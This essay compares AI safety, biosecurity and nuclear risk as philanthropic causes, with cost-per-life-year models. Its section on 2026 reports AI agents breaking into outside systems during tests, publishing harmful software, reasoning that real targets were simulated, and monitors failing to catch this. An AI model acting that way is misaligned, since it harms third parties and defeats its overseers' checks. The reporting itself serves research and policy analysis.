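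His remaining objection is that training does not pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her cross the road, but a decent person's wish to help her is not just luck. Upbringing made that wish likely, and training might do the same for good preferences in an AI system.

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney considers a system that can rank final outcomes in any way, rather than one that collects rewards state by state, and he draws its ranking at random without favouring any outcome. Under these more general conditions, he shows that power, on several definitions, is still useful for most goals. But he also proves that a system's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. One option might give it control of a port and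 another control of a mine, and its preference can't be predicted without knowing its goals.

This limit matters less as a system gets closer to absolute power. A system that could bring about any outcome could bring about the one it ranks highest, whatever that is, so no other option could serve it better. The result is therefore most informative in the case that worries longtermists, where a system has a good chance of taking over.

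Even so, Tarsney's result does not show that such a system would harm anyone, because it does not specify the system's goals. A system that valued human self-government highly might decline to take control, or might use its power to protect self-government. Tarsney aims to defend only one premise of the argument and is unsure whether alignment will be hard. The theorems cannot settle Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment difficulty, because that depends on which goals real training produces, and finding that out requires looking at how real systems behave.

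### What AI agents did in 2026

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a configuration error. In the incident Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

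Anthropic identified two faults, which it calls biased reasoning (reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness (continuing a task when this could do harm). Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not. When researchers restarted the model from points in the record and made those signs clearer, it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

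An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

These incidents give some support to both sides. The models gained access to other people's systems because it helped with their task, a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. This behavior is much closer to Thorstad's picture of imperfect systems than to a bid for control.

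Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has asked the evaluator METR to investigate independently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions, so the configuration error is not the whole explanation.

A United Nations panel of 40 experts drew a darker conclusion from another case, in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel warns that current training methods can lead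 agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal their actions. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety.

### Misbehaviour and the end of humanity

In February 2026, before these incidents came to light, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also described current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the February report, so its judgement is not independent. It added that studies of shutdown resistance, self-copying and similar behaviour are evidence of separate abilities, not of whether a system could combine them to escape human control.

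The incidents are mostly relevant to the middle of Carlsmith's argument. They are evidence that developers can release systems without knowing how they will behave, which makes alignment look harder. The damage was far below his $1 trillion threshold. Disempowerment depends on whether much more capable systems could defeat governments, companies and other AI systems that were all trying to stop them. A model breaking into a company's database while nobody is watching is very weak evidence about that.

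People on both sides also expected trouble of this kind, so evidence of it does little to decide between them. Carlsmith predicted early failures, and most of the 2026 panel's superforecasters expected serious accidents from AI while giving a low probability of catastrophe.

Warnings may even lower the risk. If the incidents persuade someone to raise the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 60%, Carlsmith's total rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. But if the same person now expects governments and developers to respond more firmly, and cuts the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 25%, the total falls to 4.8%. Carlsmith mentions nuclear power, which some countries cut back after accidents, and human cloning, which people have largely avoided for ethical reasons. He also notes that correction could fail if capabilities grow too fast for people to learn from each failure, or if developers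 patch the visible faults without solving the underlying problem.

### What safety research has achieved

Carlsmith deliberately did not ask what anyone could do to reduce the risk. A funder has to, since the ranking also depends on tractability.

Researchers have several partial methods. One is interpretability, which means examining a model's internal workings. Others involve using one AI system to supervise another, or monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A newer approach, AI control, is meant to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues still describe it as nascent.

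Anthropic's tests give one measure of progress. In a simulated version of a flawed cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, and that its new live monitors reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents.

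The same investigation exposed weaknesses in the methods. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed such serious misalignment, and the company could not find a single root cause afterwards. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The improved results also come from simulations, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world.

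Testing is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence of safety when a model can tell it is being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed a system's awareness of whether it is in training or in use as a precondition for dangerous power-seeking.

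As of late 2026, researchers can often reduce a fault once they have found it, but they cannot rule out that serious faults remain. A fall from 80% to 30% in one kind of misbehaviour does not mean that existential risk has fallen by a similar proportion. Nobody has measured the fraction of existential risk that safety research removes, and published guesses differ enormously.

Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. The field then had about 400 people. If employing each of them cost $500,000 a year, McAleese's guess implies that $200 million would lower the risk by about one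 percentage point, which is about 5,000 times the reduction per dollar that Greaves and MacAskill assumed.

Part of the difference arises because Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose a low risk, while McAleese assumed that someone builds the system. Still, a factor of 5,000 is as large as AI's lead over pandemics in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, and an error that large in the other direction would remove the lead.

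### How crowded the field has become

AI safety is far less neglected than it once was. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time equivalent workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and similar work. A reader objected that the count omitted dozens of organisations, and the author replied that the search had not found the ones the reader named. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important AI challenges, still far fewer than work on climate change.

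Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving is expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times its 2024 total. The 80,000 Hours scoring framework assumes that, for a fixed level of solvability, each doubling of resources does the same amount of good. If so, a sixfold increase in the whole field's resources would cut the value of the next dollar to a sixth. AI safety's neglectedness score would fall by about one and a half points on the framework's logarithmic scale. But Coefficient Giving is only one funder, and some of this money will pay for several years of work.

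80,000 Hours estimates that spending on engineered pandemics is $1–2 billion a year. Spending on AI safety may now be similar, so a donor in 2026 can no longer assume that AI safety is more neglected.

McAleese expected diminishing returns as researchers took the easiest opportunities first, but he also thought their work would become more useful as dangerous systems drew nearer, because they could experiment on systems that resembled the dangerous ones. Alignment researchers in 2026, for example, can study agents that have broken into companies, which researchers in 2016 could only imagine. McAleese guessed that these effects would roughly cancel out and that progress would be steady. No data confirm this, but it is a plausible reason why the value of the next dollar may have fallen by less than a factor of six.

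Philanthropic money probably does more good when it funds safety research that AI companies would not pay for themselves. Companies lose customers if their agents damage other people's systems, so they have a commercial reason to fix that problem. They have less reason to pay for work on faults that would only appear in much more capable systems, or on warnings that might delay a profitable product. Qureshi similarly says that incentives do not necessarily favour work on the most serious risks.

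### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research also makes AI more useful, and so may lead to dangerous systems sooner. The standard example is a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, which trains a system on people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. Researchers developed it partly to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT, which attracted a lot of money and attention to AI.

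McAleese's guess can be used to estimate how much such acceleration might raise the risk. If a year of extra research lowers the risk by one percentage point, a project that brings superintelligence forward by a month raises it by about 0.08 percentage points. The project would have to reduce the risk by more than that in some other way to be worth doing. This calculation leaves out the benefits of faster progress and any increase in other dangers during a delay.

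Yet funders cannot avoid the problem by supporting safety methods that have no commercial use. Carlsmith points out that if a safe design costs more or performs worse, a cautious developer who adopts it will fall behind less cautious rivals. Companies are most likely to use methods that improve their products. Work on detecting misbehaviour or deciding when to stop a release seems less likely to speed up AI, although a reliable monitor could make companies more willing to give their agents freedom.

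### How AI changes the other dangers

Advocates of putting AI first often argue that it affects every other cause. It could make other dangers worse. Qureshi warns that malicious people could use AI to design new biological weapons even if nobody ever builds a system with human-level general intelligence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

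McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence could eliminate all later existential risks, for example by inventing protective technologies. He distinguishes risks that build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, such as nuclear war, from the single jump in risk when someone first builds a superintelligent system. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to reduce the jump but lets the other risks accumulate.

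On Ord's figures, the risks other than AI add up to about 9% over a century, or roughly 0.09 percentage points a year if spread evenly. McAleese guesses that a year of alignment research would reduce AI risk by eleven times that amount. Delaying advanced AI would therefore lower the total risk as long as a year of research achieved at least a tenth of what he expected. He adds that delay could itself be dangerous if computing power kept accumulating, because capabilities might then jump suddenly.

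If superintelligence would end the other dangers, the value of working on them depends on when it arrives. If it arrives safely in ten years, only the pandemics and wars of those ten years matter to existential risk. Spreading Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and nuclear war evenly over the century gives risks of about 0.3% and 0.01% for that decade, while most of his 10% for AI could still fall within it. This difference in risk is a better argument for putting AI first than the hope that AI will solve everything, because a civilisation that avoids a pandemic in the meantime gains the same safe future as one that avoids an AI takeover.

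The argument holds only if AI does not make that decade much more dangerous. If AI raised the yearly risk from engineered pandemics tenfold, ten years would carry as much of that risk as Ord expected in the whole century. Alignment research would not necessarily help, since a system that does what its user wants can also help a user who wants to start a pandemic. Preventing that requires restrictions on what models will do for any user, or defences that work whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

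## Engineered pandemics and the case for biosecurity

Defences of that kind are part of biosecurity, which longtermist organisations usually rank just behind AI safety. Unlike the case for AI safety, the case for biosecurity can draw on past catastrophes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, the Black Death killed about 10% of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza killed between 2.5% and 5%.

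Neither came close to ending humanity, and longtermists mostly do not expect a natural pandemic to do so. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging. Air travel and crowded cities help diseases spread, while sanitation, vaccines and better general health limit the harm. Williams reports that most forecasters in the 2022 tournament set their forecasts for natural pathogens below the historical rate, most often because of advances in medicine and other technology.

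### Why engineered pathogens worry longtermists more

Ord feared engineered pathogens mainly because an attacker may aim to kill people, whereas evolution does not. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, add that each of the worst properties a disease can have exists in some known disease, but no known disease has them all. People might use biotechnology to combine these properties, which evolution is unlikely to do.

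Historians count seven state biological weapons programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon that could end humanity, but they think deterrence could give a state reason to try. They also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

The record of actual attacks is much less alarming. A 2015 risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific listed 24 biological crimes over 25 years, which together caused one death. It also listed 42 terrorist incidents over 42 years, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters were fatal, killing five people. 80,000 Hours notes that many past weapons programmes, including state-run ones, failed because of practical difficulties, and that better biotechnology probably advances the underlying science more than it removes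 these difficulties.

Specialists also disagree about whether to worry more about attacks or accidents. 80,000 Hours thinks a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack, but guesses that deliberate misuse is the greater danger because an attacker can choose the most harmful pathogen and release it where it will do the most damage. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to Covid-19, says he worries most about a mixture of the two, in which a deliberate programme accidentally releases a pathogen.

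### Could a disease kill everyone?

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that sceptics have good reasons to think extinction by disease unlikely. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and defeat every attempt to detect, treat or contain it. Disease has rarely wiped out other species either. A 2006 study cited by 80,000 Hours found that disease had contributed to fewer than 4% of known plant and animal extinctions since 1500. As examples of such extinctions, Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention several amphibians and only one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island.

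The worst human losses from disease occurred in the Americas after Europeans arrived, when several new diseases reached people who had no immunity to them. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their population. The same proportional loss worldwide today would be far worse than any disaster in history, but about 160 million people would survive. Engineered pandemics are therefore an existential risk only if they could be much worse than any known epidemic or cause a collapse from which the survivors never recover. There is some reason to doubt the second possibility, since societies have recovered from pandemics that killed as much as half their population. But those pandemics were regional, so people from elsewhere could trade with the survivors or resettle the land.

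#### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are the best-known candidate for something much worse. Many molecules in living things can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but all known life uses the same set, with right-handed DNA and proteins built from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody can build one yet, but it might become possible in less than a decade.

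In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, warned that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria unless research shows that it is safe. Some of them had been working towards doing so. The group argued that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural predators would keep their numbers down. If the bacteria spread through soil and dust, living in a contaminated area could resemble living with a severe immune deficiency.

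This possibility weakens some of the sceptics' arguments, which mostly concern diseases that pass from person to person. Remoteness protects people less if the danger is in the environment. In a discussion of the forum post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, one participant put the chance of an existential biological catastrophe at about 1 in 10 million, arguing that it would have to make the Earth's surface unliveable for a long time. The participant acknowledged not having looked into mirror bacteria.

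The science is still new, and 80,000 Hours says only that mirror life has some chance of being the most dangerous biological risk now known. But the scientists think the benefits of mirror organisms are small and that safer methods could probably provide them, so researchers seem to have unusually little to lose by agreeing not to make them, far less than AI developers would lose by agreeing to stop.

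### The 2017 cost-effectiveness model

Even a very small chance of extinction can justify a large programme if one counts future generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie tested this with a simple formula:

**cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)**

*C* is the cost of the programme, *N* the expected number of catastrophes in a century without it, *L* the number of life-years each would destroy, and *R* the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

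Their programme would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank estimated that this would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a century of this protection would cost $250 billion. They assumed it would remove only 1% of extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everyone would probably design a pathogen to overcome medical defences. For *L*, they assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, and rounded the result to 10¹⁶ life-years.

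If the chance of extinction is 2% per century, the programme saves 0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01 = 2 trillion life-years in expectation. Dividing $250 billion by 2 trillion gives 12.5 cents per life-year.

That 2% comes from the first of their three ways of estimating *N*, an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use these figures as the ends of a range, so for engineered pandemics alone, the survey supports only the low-cost end of that range.

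Another estimate starts with the risk of accidents in research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% yearly chance of such an accident in the United States causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. Using 1 in 100 instead would make the programme a hundred times as cost-effective.

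Their last method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars, which roughly follow a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common, whatever the starting size. If that pattern held, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large lead to extinction, the risk is 0.014% per century. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 0.005%. The table shows these two figures as the ends of a range, but adding them makes more sense because they describe separate dangers. The total of about 0.02% lowers the cost to around $13 per life-year.

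| Basis for the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year | Cost with a 1% discount rate | Cost with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risky research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

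The estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but the programme looks cheap under all of them if future lives count fully. If the aim is only to prevent attacks of the sizes seen so far, the programme costs between $250,000 and $250 million per life-year saved.

The last two columns show the results when the value of a life-year falls by 1% or 5% for each year of delay, so that distant generations count for almost nothing. Health services in rich countries typically consider a cost below $100,000 per year of healthy life reasonable. The programme still meets that standard on the survey's estimates, but not on the other two. With a 5% discount rate, it meets the standard only if the chance of extinction is above about 1 in 4,000 per century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie give a much higher threshold of 1 in 10,000 per year, or about 1% per century, but their own results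 don't require one that high.

### What later dangers do to the result

The model assumes that if humanity avoids extinction by disease, it gets the whole million-year future. Thorstad objects that some other danger could end humanity soon afterwards. Let *r* be the total existential risk per century and *b* the part of it that comes from biology, with both the same in every century. Ten billion people live 10¹² life-years per century, so the expected future is 10¹² × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …], which comes to about 10¹² × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. A programme that permanently removes 1% of the biological risk lowers *r* to *r* − 0.01*b*, and this adds

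**10¹² × 0.01b ÷ [r(r − 0.01b)] life-years.**

If the total risk is 20% per century and the biological risk is 2%, the programme adds 10¹² × 0.0002 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1998), or about 5 billion life-years. Each costs $50, which is 400 times the original 12.5 cents.

If the total risk is only 1%, the biological risk cannot be 2%. If biology accounts for the whole 1%, the programme adds about a trillion life-years, at 25 cents each. That cost is twice the original figure only because the biological risk is half as large. Otherwise, a total risk of 1% gives almost exactly the original results, since dividing 10¹² by 0.01 twice gives 10¹⁶.

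Thorstad also doubts that people today can lower the risk in distant centuries. If the programme removes 1% of the biological risk in this century only, the gain is 10¹² × 0.01*b* ÷ *r*. That is a billion life-years at $250 each in the first example and 10 billion at $25 each in the second. This version is closer to the programme Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced, because their $250 billion buys a single century of protection.

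| Basis for the estimate | Permanent cut, total risk 20% | Permanent cut, total risk 1% | One century, total risk 20% | One century, total risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $50 to $2,000 | $0.25 to $5 | $250 to $10,000 | $25 to $500 |
| Risky research | $12,500 to $625,000 | $31 to $1,600 | $62,500 to $3.1 million | $3,100 to $156,000 |
| Power laws | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $36,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

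The survey row differs from the one in Thorstad's 2023 working paper, which starts the range at 0.5% instead of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 0.05%. This error makes the highest cost in his row ten times too low, so correcting it strengthens his criticism.

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best global health charities. The one-century programme costs $25 × *r* ÷ *b* per life-year, where *r* is the total risk and *b* is the biological risk, so it is more cost-effective than the charities only if biology accounts for more than a quarter of the total risk. On Ord's figures, with a biological risk of 1 in 30 and a total risk of 1 in 6, the programme would cost $125 per life-year, slightly more than the charities, if the total risk stayed that high in every later century.

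In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues from this formula that a high existential risk can weaken the case for working to reduce it, although people who think humanity is in great danger usually draw the opposite conclusion. If the risk never falls, surviving this century gains only 1 ÷ *r* centuries on average, which is five at a total risk of 20%. The standard reply is the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing. In that case, the original 10¹⁶ life-years may be about right.

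Such a fall in risk would be worth less if the population shrank. Thorstad cites projections by Geruso and Spears in which fertility settles below replacement level, leaving at most about 30 billion people still to be born. Even if the future were safe and each of them lived for a hundred years, together they would live only as many years as Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumed population of 10 billion would in three centuries. Demographic forecasts over such periods are very uncertain, but so is the assumption that 10 billion people will live on Earth for a million years.

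These corrections matter a great deal to a donor choosing between biosecurity and malaria nets, but much less to one choosing between biosecurity and AI safety. Surviving an AI catastrophe this century also gains 1 ÷ *r* centuries, so that term cancels out of the comparison.

### How AI may change the odds

All three of the 2017 estimates predate the AI systems that people now fear could help an attacker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were, by accident or on purpose, to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

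Most participants did not expect AI to do so well on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

The specialists also thought safeguards would help a great deal. In a scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. If these forecasts are right, two fairly ordinary policies could remove most of the danger that AI adds.

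The survey's respondents may not be representative. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* reports that the organisers invited about 1,500 experts, warning them that it would take between 5 and 15 hours, and only 3% finished. People willing to spend that long on the subject may well be more worried about it than their colleagues. The post also describes a 2026 survey by Sabra and colleagues, who approached 25 experienced biosecurity experts and received 13 responses. Those experts were seriously concerned about engineered pathogens but slightly more concerned about natural ones. This is the reverse of the usual longtermist view, though the sample is too small to settle the matter.

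A later experiment suggests that a high score on a written test exaggerates the practical danger. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks, some with access to the AI models of mid-2025 and some with only the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

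After learning this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. The trial is already old by AI standards, and it is weak evidence about trained scientists, who could make better use of a model's advice. Laboratory skill is still a barrier, though. In August 2026 Axios reported that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that kill bacteria, but the work still took a lot of manual labour and was many steps away from a virus that infects people.

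An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would also fall far short of extinction, as Covid-19 did with at least seven million recorded deaths. The power law is one way to relate the risk of such an epidemic to the risk of extinction. With one attack a year, it implies a yearly chance of about 0.3% that an attack kills more than 100,000 people, which happens to match the specialists' starting figure. If AI raised that chance to 1.5% and the pattern still held for larger attacks, the extinction risk would rise from about 0.014% to 0.07% per century. That is still about a fiftieth of Ord's estimate. Reaching his figure requires assuming that biotechnology will make the worst attacks far more common than the pattern of past attacks implies.

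80,000 Hours now puts the chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction in the next hundred years between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The upper end matches the median estimate of the tournament's biology experts, though only seven of them answered. If total risk is 20%, the one-century version of Thorstad's model gives a cost per life-year of $50,000 for the lower estimate and $500 for the higher one, and neither beats the best global health charities. If total risk is 1%, the costs fall to $2,500 and $25, and only the $25 figure beats those charities.

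### What governments spend, and what more money could buy

Pandemic prevention is neglected only if it is defined narrowly. An April 2024 estimate put world spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks at about $130 billion, and 80,000 Hours reports that US biodefence spending rose from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. But Gregory Lewis, who contributed to the 80,000 Hours article, once estimated that the world spends the equivalent of only about $1 billion a year on reducing the very worst biological risks. Most of that came from work that has other goals but also reduces these risks.

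When Millett and Snyder-Beattie wrote, the international treaty that bans biological weapons had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million a year to run. The equivalent organisation for chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million and more than 450 posts. A donor or a small country could therefore greatly expand the biological weapons treaty's staff, although more staff would not by themselves bring the power to investigate suspected violations.

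The $250 billion programme is probably not the best way to spend money on reducing extinction risk, because most of the money would go to ordinary health care. 80,000 Hours highlights three more targeted approaches. One is to sequence all the genetic material in waste water or nasal swabs, which could reveal a new pathogen before anyone has symptoms. Another is to restrict access to dangerous information and materials, for example by screening DNA orders. The third is to stockpile protective equipment.

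The reason for assuming a 1% reduction in the model does not apply to protective equipment. Someone designing a pathogen may find a way round a vaccine, but the pathogen still has to get into people's bodies. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-developed the 2017 model, now favours reusable rubber respirators, which cost less than $50 each, typically filter out 99% of particles and can last over ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity estimate that enough of them for essential workers worldwide would cost about $50 billion over 20 years.

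That is $2.5 billion a year, the same as the 2017 programme. If the respirators removed 10% of the biological risk instead of 1%, every cost in the table of Thorstad's corrections would be a tenth as high. The $250 in the one-century case would become $25, which is lower than the global health charities' cost even with a total risk of 20%. No trial can measure how much extinction risk a stockpile removes, and respirators would do little against a pathogen that destroyed crops. But the guess about how much risk they remove affects the result as much as the choice between Thorstad's model and the original.

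80,000 Hours thinks work on catastrophic pandemics is somewhat less pressing than work on AI, though probably not massively less. It considers AI more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, but says that biosecurity experts agree more about what to do and already know of several measures that would very likely help. Biosecurity may therefore be more tractable, and a donor who finds it hard to tell which catastrophe is more likely could reasonably choose it for that reason.

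### Counting only people alive today

Governments may have reason to spend more on biosecurity even if they don't care about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

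Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of humanity, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per death prevented, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the total benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

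The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is a judgement, and the result depends on it. Starting from Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade, so the package has to remove about a twentieth of that risk. If the package removed only 1% of the risk, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for their health programme, the benefit would be about $120 billion and the package would fail the test.

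The spending is also divided very unevenly between the causes. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI. If the AI work accounted for most of the risk reduction, the whole package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the biosecurity spending would fail on its own.

They also have a separate argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't depend on an estimate of extinction risk. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. This is the firmest argument for biosecurity spending because it relies on something that has already happened. AI safety has no equivalent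 argument, since no AI disaster has done damage on that scale.

The argument is weaker for a donor who could help people anywhere in the world. If the chance of extinction is 2%, and we count only the eight billion people now alive, with about 40 years left each, the 2017 programme would cost about $3,900 per life-year. That is good value by the standards of a rich country's health service, but about 40 times what it costs to save a life-year through the best global health charities. A donor who cares only about present people would need a much more effective programme, or one whose benefits in ordinary outbreaks justify the cost.

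The argument from benefits to people alive today fails completely for measures that would hardly help them. Shulman and Thornley's main example is refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. These would save very few of today's people, so almost all their value lies in the generations that might follow. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists try to persuade the public to pay for such measures, and that governments provide only as much as voters are willing to fund.

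## Nuclear disarmament and other ways to reduce nuclear risk

Preventing nuclear war is a strong candidate for spending meant to help people alive today. 80,000 Hours thinks there is about a one in ten chance that a nuclear war kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, which gives the average person roughly a 1% chance of dying in one. Longtermists still usually rank nuclear war well below AI and engineered pandemics, because they expect enough people to survive even a very large war for humanity to recover.

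### A likely war that would probably leave survivors

80,000 Hours estimates a 20–50% chance of a nuclear war of any size and a 0.01% existential risk from nuclear war. Together, these estimates imply that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 nuclear wars would be existential catastrophes. That range would be much wider if it reflected all published estimates of the existential risk, which run from 0.005% to 1% according to 80,000 Hours.

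| Chance of nuclear war in a century | Existential risk | Implied chance that a war is existential |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.005% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 20% | 0.01% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 20% | 1% | 1 in 20 |

The chance of nuclear war makes little difference to the ranking. Even if war were certain, 80,000 Hours' 0.01% estimate of existential risk from nuclear war would rise only to between 0.02% and 0.05%, at most a twentieth of a 1% risk from AI. The table's estimates of the chance that a nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe vary 500-fold. That chance would have to be between 7% and 17% for the risk from nuclear war to match Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics.

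Ord's estimate for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000, assumes that 2% of full-scale wars would be existential. If only wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity could be existential, 80,000 Hours' figures imply that about 0.1% of those wars would be. Ord and 80,000 Hours disagree much more about what happens after a large war than about how likely one is.

Some estimates fall outside the published range. The table that 80,000 Hours compiled includes one by David Denkenberger that implies a 20% existential risk by 2100, and one by Vasco Grilo that implies about 1 in 2 billion.

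Estimates of the chance of nuclear war also vary, partly because people define it differently. Converted to probabilities by 2100, they range from Metaculus's 19% for a nuclear exchange to a 2005 expert survey's 82% for any nuclear attack. Most of the original forecasts covered ten years or less. 80,000 Hours extended them by assuming that the risk is the same and independent each year, and it warns that this may inflate the results.

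### From the first explosions to extinction

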